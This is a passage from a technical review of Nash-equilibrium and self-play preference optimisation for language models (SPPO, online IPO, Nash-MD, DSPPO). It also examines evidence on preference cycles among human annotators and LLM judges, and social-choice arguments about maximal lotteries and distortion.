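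Taking logarithms of the update gives

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, the value it would have if every response won half the time. It then minimises the average of

(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])²

over responses sampled from π_t. The approximation is good when steps are small or win rates are close to one half. Even in the first round of the example with η = 10, log Z is 5.17 and η/2 is 5.

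SPPO gives each response its own target instead of cancelling Z by taking differences between responses, as DPO does, because a loss based on differences can fall while both responses become less likely.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, does use differences. According to Wu and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, DNO fits the gaps between win rates with a cross-entropy loss and has a finite-sample guarantee. They say that the version Rosset and colleagues ran, however, was iterative DPO with the ordinary DPO loss. It added responses written by GPT-4 to the data and built the pairs from numerical scores that GPT-4 gave to individual responses. These scores put the responses to each prompt in a single order, so the labels couldn't have contained a cycle, and any gains from this version didn't come from handling cycles.

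Huang and colleagues group Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) with SPPO as methods that seek the equilibrium of one fixed preference model.

#### Online IPO

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that IPO becomes a self-play method when only its data changes and its loss stays the same. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy and has a preference model label them.

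Online training can converge only to a policy that is the best response to data drawn from itself, which makes that policy the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove the stronger result that each gradient step of online IPO points, on average, in the same direction as a step of self-play in the regularised game. The two methods differ in practice because online IPO updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can make the gradient less noisy.

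They also propose IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture like Nash-MD's, with a fixed weight b on the reference policy. The mixture is then an equilibrium of a game whose penalty is τ/(1 − b), but the trained policy is not an equilibrium.

#### What the proofs cover

| Method | Opponent | Penalty for leaving a fixed reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | No | The average policy approaches a Nash policy |
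| SPPO | Current policy | No | Training converges to an approximate Nash policy |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and reference | Yes | The latest policy approaches the regularised equilibrium at rate 1/T |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Yes | The regularised equilibrium is the fixed point |
| DSPPO | Current policy, with preferences that change between rounds | No | The average policy approaches a Nash policy at rate 1/√T |

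The newest result, from 2026, is for DSPPO, the loop in which Huang and colleagues phase in the cyclic part of their hybrid model. They prove that changing the preferences during training does not worsen the convergence rate, provided the average error in the preferences also shrinks at the rate 1/√T. Their experiments stopped before the cyclic score reached half its full weight, and they tested the latest policy, whereas the theorem covers the average policy.

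The proofs also idealise the policy and the judge. The Nash-MD theorem applies to a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, and the DSPPO theorem assumes that the network can solve each round's regression exactly. All the proofs concern the equilibrium of the preference function used in training. If that function comes from a preference model that overrates long answers, its Nash policy will be long-winded, and more rounds of training will not correct this.

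### Experiments on summaries

Google DeepMind ran the first tests on language models in 2023 and 2024. The scores are now outdated, but the comparisons within each experiment still help to distinguish the effects of self-play's components.

Munos and colleagues trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, all from the same SFT model, and had PaLM 2 Large choose between their summaries. The policies below differ in which opponent they were trained against.

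| Training opponent | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture with weight 0.125 on the SFT model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent was clearly worse. It had the lowest win rate even against that opponent, which suggests that the runs were some way from their theoretical optima, or that PaLM 2's preferences differed from those of the model used in training. Pure self-play performed about as well as RLHF. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that one approach is superior, since the RLHF policy used its own reward model and they didn't tune each method separately.

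Calandriello and colleagues did tune each method, and they included DPO. Their policies had 770 million parameters. Every method used the same 3-billion-parameter preference model to compare fresh pairs of summaries, except the reinforcement learning (RL) baseline, which used a separate reward model. They ran each method three times, and PaLM 2 again chose the winners, on 2,000 prompts for each comparison.

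| Method, with fresh samples | Win rate against RL | Win rate against online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 48.0% |
| Online SLiC | 72.8% | 50.7% |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | – |

The win rates against DPO had a standard deviation of about three or four points across pairs of runs. Online IPO's lead over DPO is therefore probably real, but Nash-MD, SLiC and DPO are too close to rank. If aiming for an equilibrium were the deciding factor, Nash-MD should have performed about as well as IPO and better than DPO.

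Beating five particular policies doesn't show that a policy is hard to beat, because a sixth policy trained for the purpose might beat it easily. The results therefore don't support Calandriello and colleagues' conclusion that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods.

The penalty chosen for IPO also makes it doubtful that training reached the equilibrium. The best setting was τ = 1, at which the equilibrium policy can make no response more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as the reference does. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the SFT model won only 1% of comparisons with the RLHF model. A policy within that factor of the SFT model could win at most 2.7% against the same opponent, yet the online IPO policy won 79% against the RL baseline. Unless this baseline was much weaker than the one in the earlier experiment, either training stopped far from the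 equilibrium or the implementation scaled the penalty differently.

### Experiments on chat models

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on general instructions. They used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and judged the policy's responses with PairRM, a pairwise model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the trained Mistral-7B policy won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo and the Llama-3-8B policy won 38.8%. SPPO training raised both win rates by more than 11 points.

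The SPPO paper reports that SPPO also outperformed iterative DPO and iterative IPO on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and a set of academic benchmarks. As training raised the PairRM score, the DPO and IPO policies tended to get worse on other benchmarks, while SPPO improved consistently. This is useful, but it concerns how well a method tolerates a small, imperfect judge and may have nothing to do with preference cycles.

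Training can also make responses longer, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the GPM, so a chat benchmark win rate that isn't adjusted for length is weak evidence for any of these methods.

### Whether handling cycles explains the gains

Fresh samples change what DPO learns, so iterative DPO may not be a clean control for whether self-play helps by handling preference cycles. Iterative DPO combines fresh samples with a loss built on Bradley–Terry. If it ignored cycles, any advantage of self-play over it could be due to handling them.

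When both responses in a pair come from the current policy, DPO training stops changing the policy once each response's predicted win rate against it equals the true win rate. In the three-response example, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the resulting online policy gives y1 about 19% of the time, y2 15% and y3 65%. Offline DPO, with the same β and reference, gave 88.4%, 0.2% and 11.4%. A policy that always gives y3 beats the offline policy in 59% of comparisons and the online policy in only 51%.

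The policy still can't represent the cycle, but the judge can, and the changing samples pass it on, as they do in self-play.

Online DPO and online IPO end up in similar places here for a simple reason. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4. When the implicit rewards are close together, DPO's condition is therefore nearly the same as the equation for the regularised equilibrium, with τ = β/4. (If developers also reset the reference to the current policy each round, DPO approximates the plain self-play update with η = 4/β, and it can circle in the same way.)

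Calandriello and colleagues emphasise the difference between online DPO and online IPO, proving that with two responses, the regularised equilibrium is never a resting point of online DPO unless annotators are evenly divided. If 80% prefer y1 and the reference is uniform, DPO at β = 1 produces y1 80% of the time and online IPO at τ = 1 produces it 57% of the time. Both make y1 the more likely response, however, and IPO at τ = 0.22 gives the same policy as DPO at β = 1. The theorem shows that the same penalty setting has different effects in the two methods, but it doesn't show that online DPO is insensitive to cyclic preferences.

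Swamy and colleagues prove that the solutions of DPO and RLHF can differ from the Nash policy, but they too say that either method might find it on average if developers repeat it often enough with fresh data. Their own experiment suggests that this may fail. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly. The control used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and kept updating a Bradley–Terry reward model during training, but it typically ended up always choosing the same option. In their robot tasks, the reward model learned from stored past behaviour as well as current behaviour. If it also did so in the three-option experiment, its scores may have been out of date for the current policy.

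#### Gains without cycles

Several results show improvements that can't have come from handling cycles. On simulated control tasks where a known reward determined every preference, SPO matched or beat repeated reward modelling. When some labels were randomly flipped, SPO did about as well as reward modelling on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

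In the most informative comparison for language models, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with different preference models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| SPPO with a Bradley–Terry judge | 48.8% |
| DSPPO with the hybrid judge | 52.2% |

Self-play with a Bradley–Terry judge, which can't express a cycle, still produced 10.4 of the 13.8 points gained, or about three-quarters. Handling cycles could have added at most the other 3.4 points, and probably added less, because the result in the last row also came from a different training schedule and a differently learned reward, and was the best of several rounds.

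Fresh samples help DPO as well. Calandriello and colleagues found that online DPO and IPO did much better than their offline versions. They caution that their set-up strongly favoured online training, since the starting model could already write good summaries.

So most of the measured improvement seems to come from judging the policy's current responses, which also helps when a reward fits the preferences perfectly. The benefit specific to self-play is a policy that is hard to beat when preferences cycle, and this has hardly been tested on language models. A test would need prompts on which human judgments are known to cycle. For each method, researchers would freeze the trained policy, train a new one to beat it according to the same judge, and measure how far the new policy's win rate rises above 50%. The language-model comparisons described here instead measure win rates against GPT-4-Turbo,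 other fixed baselines or a handful of rival policies.

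## How common non-transitive preferences are in practice

In theory, preference cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses to compare. Measured rates are much lower, and some of the measured cycles may be sampling error. The rates also depend on whether the judges are people or language models, both of which label training data.

### Theorems about random rankings

Liu and colleagues calculate the chance of a Condorcet cycle when m annotators each rank n responses. In the simplest case, every annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least

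1 − c1 exp(−c2 n)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the rankings in each group are independent of those in the others. The chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%, so the chance of a cycle among the thirty responses is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

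Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator ranks the responses from best to worst by repeatedly choosing one from those left, with probability proportional to its weight. The result requires the weights to stay between two positive bounds that don't depend on the number of responses. The constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of annotators.

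The bounds greatly affect how often cycles occur. If three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle 3.3% of the time, but with weights of 100, 10 and 1, the rate falls to about 1 in 14,000. The theorem also assumes that annotators rank independently, so shared guidelines that bring their judgments closer together would make cycles rarer than it implies.

The theorems only concern whether at least one cycle exists, which becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. But under impartial culture with three annotators, an average of 5.6% of triples are cyclic, whether there are ten responses or a thousand. Even when a cycle exists, a reward may rank most pairs correctly.

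A more basic problem with applying the theorems to preference training is that, under the Luce model, a reward function fits the population's preferences exactly. A randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ. The cycles appear only because a small group of annotators differs by chance from the population. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, going from 3 annotators to 101 cuts the chance of a cycle from 3.3% to less than 0.1%.

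Under impartial culture, adding annotators doesn't get rid of cycles, because the population is evenly divided on every pair and any majority among the annotators is due to chance. Giving every response the same reward fits this population perfectly. The cycles are real if the m annotators are the only people whose preferences matter. But if the annotators are a sample from a larger population, the theorems describe sampling error and don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will probably fail to capture human preferences.

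Another of their calculations does concern whole populations. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population is a mixture of people with those rankings. In a simulation that treated all mixtures as equally likely, about 6% had cyclic majorities (the exact figure is 1/16). This shows that cycles don't require a rare coincidence, but nobody has reason to think real populations are spread evenly over the possible mixtures.

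### Telling a cycle from sampling error

A dataset can contain many cycles even when a reward fits the population's preferences perfectly. With Luce weights of 3, 2 and 1, 60% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, 67% prefer y2 to y3, and 75% prefer y1 to y3. If a different annotator labels each pair, the three labels form the cycle y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1 with probability 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.25, or 10%. They form the opposite cycle with probability 0.40 × 0.33 × 0.75, also 10%, so one set of labels in five is cyclic.

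Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two directions around a loop are always equally likely, because the ratio of their probabilities is the product of the odds around the loop, which must be 1. In the three-response example, one direction has a probability of 26.4% and the other 3.6%. Labeling the same three pairs repeatedly would reveal this difference.

Confirming a Condorcet cycle takes more data, since all three majorities must be reliably above 50%. A 55% preference, like the one for y2 over y3, needs about 400 annotators to be two standard errors above 50%, so a panel of five or ten people is too small to confirm it.

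### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known evidence about individuals comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize rose slightly and the chance of winning fell slightly at each step. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series but the better chance when the gambles were far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment doesn't measure how common it is.

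In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute that these choices reveal intransitive preferences. A person might have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it from one trial to the next. If so, for any three options A, B and C, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to between 1 and 2. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and found that many of the results fit this account.

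The three-response example also fits it, since its probabilities add up to 1.95. Both sides can therefore be partly right, because a person may never hold a circular preference and still make choices that, over many trials, form a cycle no reward can represent.

More recently, in *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of five professional graphic designers to compare AI-generated images. For each prompt, a designer saw four images in all six pairings. Across nine criteria with 80 prompts each, this gave 3,600 sets of comparisons, and none contained a cycle. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets.

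This suggests that individual designers were very consistent. However, they kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which could have removed inconsistencies before the data were released.

### Cycles in pooled judgments

The designers' majorities did form cycles. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random panels of five people and four items from three larger datasets.

| Judgments by five people on four items | Share with a majority cycle |
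|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21% |
| Designers, depending on the criterion | 6–15% |
| MovieLens (films) | 15% |
| Sushi (types of sushi) | 11% |
| HPSv2 (images from the four best generators) | 6% |

With such small panels, many of these cycles may be sampling error. Designers split 3–2 on 47% of pairs, so one changed vote would have reversed the majority. The average majority contained 72% to 77% of the designers, depending on the criterion, while random choices would average 69%. (The paper gives 62.5% for random choices, but that is the probability of a 3–2 split.)

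The low cycle rates don't rule out factions with incompatible tastes, although Zhu and colleagues argue that they do because factions would push the rate above 21%. Some factions would raise the rate, but others would prevent cycles. If three designers share a ranking and two have the opposite one, the majority preference always matches the ranking of the three, so it never cycles.

Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) as evidence that majority cycles occur in real voting data from larger electorates, but one known case doesn't show how common they are.

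Votes on Chatbot Arena depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry model, but they do not establish a Condorcet cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses pairs of models with at least 100 votes each, after dropping ties, which made up 31% of all votes in the dataset. The cyclic part of the log-odds accounted for 4.2% of their sum of squares.

To estimate the contribution of sampling error, the paper fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and uses it to simulate 2,000 new sets. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was as large as in the real data in less than 1% of them. No individual triple was statistically significant after accounting for the number checked. But counting each tie as half a win for each model raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

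Arena votes combine many prompts, and this alone can produce a nonzero cycle sum. If voters mostly compared models A and B on programming questions but B and C on creative writing, the results might not fit one set of scores, even if a reward function fits the preferences for every prompt.

### Language models as judges

Language models now provide many preference labels, so cycles in their preferences matter even if cycles in human preferences are rare. For *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two GPT models as judges to compare answers from three language models to each instruction in AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, then averaged the resulting probabilities and counted how often the preferences were non-transitive.

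| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One ahead, two close behind | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close together, one far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that chose at random between the answers in each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is not far below that. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its preferences reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. Averaging over the two orders then leaves many probabilities near 50%, where small fluctuations determine which answer is preferred.

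Order bias also explains some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, but others remained even when changing the order reversed none of its preferences. Averaging both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced its non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. Asking the judge to reason in writing before answering reduced order bias but produced more cycles. Allowing it to declare a tie increased both order bias and the number of cycles.

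Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between 20 models over all instructions. The win rates still didn't fit Bradley–Terry exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Rankings of whole models can therefore be free of cycles even when preferences about individual answers are not.

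*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a lower rate, with 2% of GPT-4o's judgments on the Nectar dataset being intransitive. The judge used a five-point scale without written reasoning, and the researchers averaged over its possible ratings instead of taking the most likely one. The paper also reports more intransitivity with a weaker judge and with written reasoning, in line with Xu and colleagues' results.

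#### Repeated judgments from newer models

These judges are now old, and neither rate comes from many repeated judgments of the same pair. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: city populations, half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They judged each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

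Chawla and colleagues then tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the choices, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. The inconsistencies also remained significant when they held the wording and order fixed, so those two sources of bias can't fully explain them.

Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur even when preferences have a clear order, so the results don't give a rate of Condorcet cycles. In the paper's example of a cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

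Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times, much as a population contains people with different rankings. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than a model with only one. But for two of the language models, it needed more than four rankings on a task about half-lives, which has one correct order. Some of these rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values.

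#### Consistency within and between runs

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge can be inconsistent within a run or across runs, and that these are separate problems. A judge that picks a new random ranking for each run never produces a cycle within a run, but its rankings differ every time. Another judge might repeat the same cycle in every run.

In tests, three language models decided who should get housing support or emergency treatment first. The Llama model always had the fewest cycles within a run, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most consistent between runs. Developers who label each pair only once can't tell whether a cycle would persist or arose by chance, and checking one run for cycles won't show whether another run would give the same labels.

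### Inattentive annotators

Uneven attention, as in the earlier example of half-attentive annotators, can produce a nonzero cycle sum even when a true reward exists. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows how much people can differ with an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each step in the true difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a one-step difference, that means choosing correctly 61% and 94% of the time.

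The true rewards in the earlier example were 2, 1 and 0. Suppose annotators as sensitive as the best participant compare the first response with the second and the second with the third, while annotators only as sensitive as the worst participant compare the first with the third. The log-odds are 2.7, 2.7 and 0.9, so the cycle sum is 2.7 + 2.7 − 0.9 = 4.5. This is more than twice the cycle sum in the three-response example, even though the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher true reward.

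Inattention can't create a Condorcet cycle on its own because it only shrinks the log-odds, which at worst turns a preference into a tie. But a default that differs from pair to pair can create a cycle, as order bias does.

The paper proves that choices alone can't separate rewards from attention and defaults, because for any set of rewards, some combination of attention and defaults would produce the same choices. Response times might help, since participants in the bar experiment took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. If choices split evenly and responses were slow, that would suggest a close comparison, although judging angles may not be a good guide to judging text.

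### Why training data may hide cycles

Many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, so they can't show a cycle among three responses to the same prompt. A cycle in people's preferences can still affect training when a model generalises across prompts. Suppose most people prefer detailed explanations to brief ones, brief ones to humorous ones, and humorous ones to detailed ones. If each prompt has only one of these pairs, a network that treats every prompt separately can fit all the labels, but the labels don't determine how it ranks the missing pairs.

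For a network that represents the prompts as similar, the cycle will instead appear across prompts. If the three kinds of pair are equally common and the majorities equally large, the network will learn to give all three styles the same reward. The remaining loss would look like ordinary disagreement among annotators.

Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't necessarily reveal cycles either. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that OpenAI's annotators for an early RLHF model ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. But comparisons taken from one annotator's ranking can't form a cycle. A cycle can appear only if different annotators judge the same responses or one annotator judges the pairs separately.

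Cycles also disappear when the chosen response is drawn from a good source and the rejected response is drawn independently from a bad one, by the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues described earlier. They also prove the converse, that some pair of independent sources would produce any preference probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model can represent. A good Bradley–Terry fit therefore can't show whether the transitive order came from annotators' judgments or from the way developers built the pairs. The theorem doesn't cover data in which a judge picks the better of two sampled responses, because the judge's choice generally makes the chosen and rejected responses depend on each other.

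#### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues offer a more favourable account of reward learning. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and their labels may form cycles. They prove that, under these conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and recovers the whole majority ranking if there is no cycle.

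The proof uses the fact that each recorded preference is either 0% or 100%. A response's average win rate is then its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate, and a response that beats all the others has the most wins.

However, the "majority" here is one annotator's choice, which may differ from the population's. In the earlier example where 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, A is the population's Condorcet winner. With one label per pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 35% of the time. Training fits the labels in either case, so the response it favors depends largely on chance.

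With only one label per pair, cyclic preferences can also look transitive. If one random annotator labels each pair in the three-response example, the labels have a 70% chance of containing no cycle. Training then puts y1, y3 or y2 first, with overall probabilities of 32%, 27% and 11%. In the other 30% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get equal rewards.

The theorem therefore gives limited support to Xiao and colleagues' explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. It also doesn't cover datasets that leave some pairs unlabelled. If a network learns from many similar prompts, their combined labels move training back towards the population's average win rates, which can favour B over A.

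For datasets with several annotators per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the individual votes with one label for the majority's choice. They call this Copeland RLHF, after a voting rule that ranks candidates by the number of opponents they beat. This method would rank A first in the example above if there were enough annotators to identify each majority. With five annotators and a true preference of 55%, the recorded majority would be wrong 41% of the time.

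## Which response to give when preferences cycle

Even if annotators' preferences are known to form a cycle and a pairwise model represents it exactly, the language model still has to answer the prompt. Researchers have defended three ways of choosing the answer: following majority preferences, maximising people's average satisfaction, and not pooling the preferences of people who disagree.

### Following the majorities

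Voting theorists studied the Nash policy decades before anyone applied it to language models. They call it a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. The margin between two options is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options whose average margin against any other distribution is at least zero. The Nash policy meets this condition because no other policy beats it more than half the time.

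Liu and colleagues use five annotators to show how this differs from fitting a reward. Two rank the responses y1 > y2 > y3, and three rank them y3 > y1 > y2. There is no cycle. y3 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Nash policy always gives y3. But y1 has the highest average win rate, 70% against 60% for y3 and 20% for y2, because all five annotators prefer it to y2. If every pair is sampled equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives y1 the highest reward. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, DPO would produce y1 95% of the time.

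Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that this choice depends on an irrelevant option. Without y2, a fitted reward would favour y3, which three of the five annotators prefer to y1. Adding y2, which nobody ranks first, switches the choice to y1.

Near-copies of a response cause a similar problem, and language models produce many of them. If the developer adds two more copies of y3 to the three-response example, y1's average win rate falls from 60% to 50%, while each copy of y3 averages 51%, so DPO ranks y3 first instead of y1. The Nash policy still gives y3 or one of its copies two-thirds of the time, however many copies there are.

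Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite Brandl and Brandt's (2020) theorem that, among rules that may choose at random, only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of the main conditions in Arrow's theorem.

One can still defend y1 in the five-annotator example, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while two rank y3 last. Majority rule does not measure how low the losing side ranks the winner.

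#### What the majorities leave open

Developers normally add a KL penalty, which means the guarantee for Condorcet winners no longer holds exactly. With five annotators, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives y3 64% of the time, y1 31% and y2 5%.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the majorities alone don't determine how often to give each response. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study preference games that use some other function of the preference probability as the payoff. They prove that such a game always selects a Condorcet winner exactly when the payoff for a majority preference is never lower than for a tie and the payoff for a minority preference is always lower. A preference model with inaccurate probabilities therefore still leads to the right Condorcet winner if it gets every majority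 right. A small error won't reverse a lopsided majority, but it can reverse one of 51%.

In a cycle, the exact payoff matters more. These are the equilibrium policies for the three-response example under three payoffs, all of which select a Condorcet winner when one exists:

| Payoff | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability (the Nash policy) | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 10% | 20% | 70% |
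| 1 for a majority, −1 for a minority | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Liu and colleagues see the Nash policy's mixing of responses as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences that a reward-trained policy would drop if the penalty were negligible. But the mixture doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. Eight of the 20 annotators in the three-response example rank y1 first, yet the Nash policy gives y1 only 11% of the time. If a 51% majority prefers one response to every other, the Nash policy always gives that response.

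The Nash policy can leave out a response that belongs to the cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle, but the policy divides its probability equally among three of them. The fourth beats one of those three and loses to the other two, and overall it wins only 44% of comparisons with the mixture.

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff can't give full control over the mixture. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer y1 to y2 and a developer wants the policy to produce y1 80% of the time. The Nash policy would always produce y1. No smooth payoff that developers could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

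### Maximising average welfare

Rankings don't record how much people care. The five annotators' rankings are compatible with either of these sets of utilities, where 1 is the highest possible satisfaction and 0 the lowest:

| | Three annotators: y3 / y1 | Two annotators: y3 / y1 | Average for y3 | Average for y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority nearly indifferent | 1 / 0.9 | 0 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
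| Minority nearly indifferent | 1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 1 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Someone who wants the highest average utility should choose y1 in the first case and y3 in the second. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how close a method can get to that goal using only comparisons.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β[u(y) − u(y')]). Here β describes how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility. Developers don't set it, unlike the β in DPO. If users choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

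A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for whichever possible population makes this ratio largest. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may lose half of the achievable utility.

#### Why some loss is unavoidable

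Suppose that 19% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. At β = 4.6, the first group chooses A over another response 99% of the time and the second group does so 39% of the time, so users overall choose A almost exactly half the time.

All the other pairs are also evenly divided, so single comparisons from anonymous users don't distinguish A from the other responses. But A's average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. The second group's utility gap is a tenth as large as the first group's, but it moves their choices 11 points away from an even split, compared with 49 points for the first group. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so comparisons understate strong preferences relative to weak ones.

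Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 4.6, this is 2.34. It grows with β, so the guarantee gets worse as users choose more reliably. This happens because users who always choose the response they like more don't reveal how much more they like it.

#### Bounds for Nash learning, RLHF and DPO

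Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. The proof compares the Nash policy with the best policy, meaning the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time. For any one user, the probability of preferring y to y' exceeds one half by at most β[u(y)/4 − ℓ × u(y')], where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Averaging over users and responses shows that a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which matches the limit above.

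The bounds at β = 4.6 are as follows. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two are equivalent in this model.

| Method | Unrestricted policy | Policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | At least exponential growth in β |

If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of RLHF and DPO has no upper bound.

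A small case shows why a KL limit hurts reward-based training. There are three responses and two groups of users:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

C is by far the best response, but suppose the reference policy produces it so rarely that the KL limit prevents the trained policy from choosing it. The trained policy must then choose between A and B. At β = 4.6, 69% of users prefer A to B, and the Nash policy chooses A.

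However, if C appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as A or B, the fitted rewards depend almost entirely on how often A and B beat C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A does so 4.4% of the time, so B gets the higher reward. RLHF and DPO then favour B, whose average utility is about a fifth of A's.

The example relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when developers draw the pairs from the reference policy, which is a common way to collect them. The bounds also describe the worst-case population, so they don't show that Nash learning gives higher average utility in an ordinary one. Using them also means accepting that one person's utility of 0.5 counts the same as another's.

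#### Guarantees for each group

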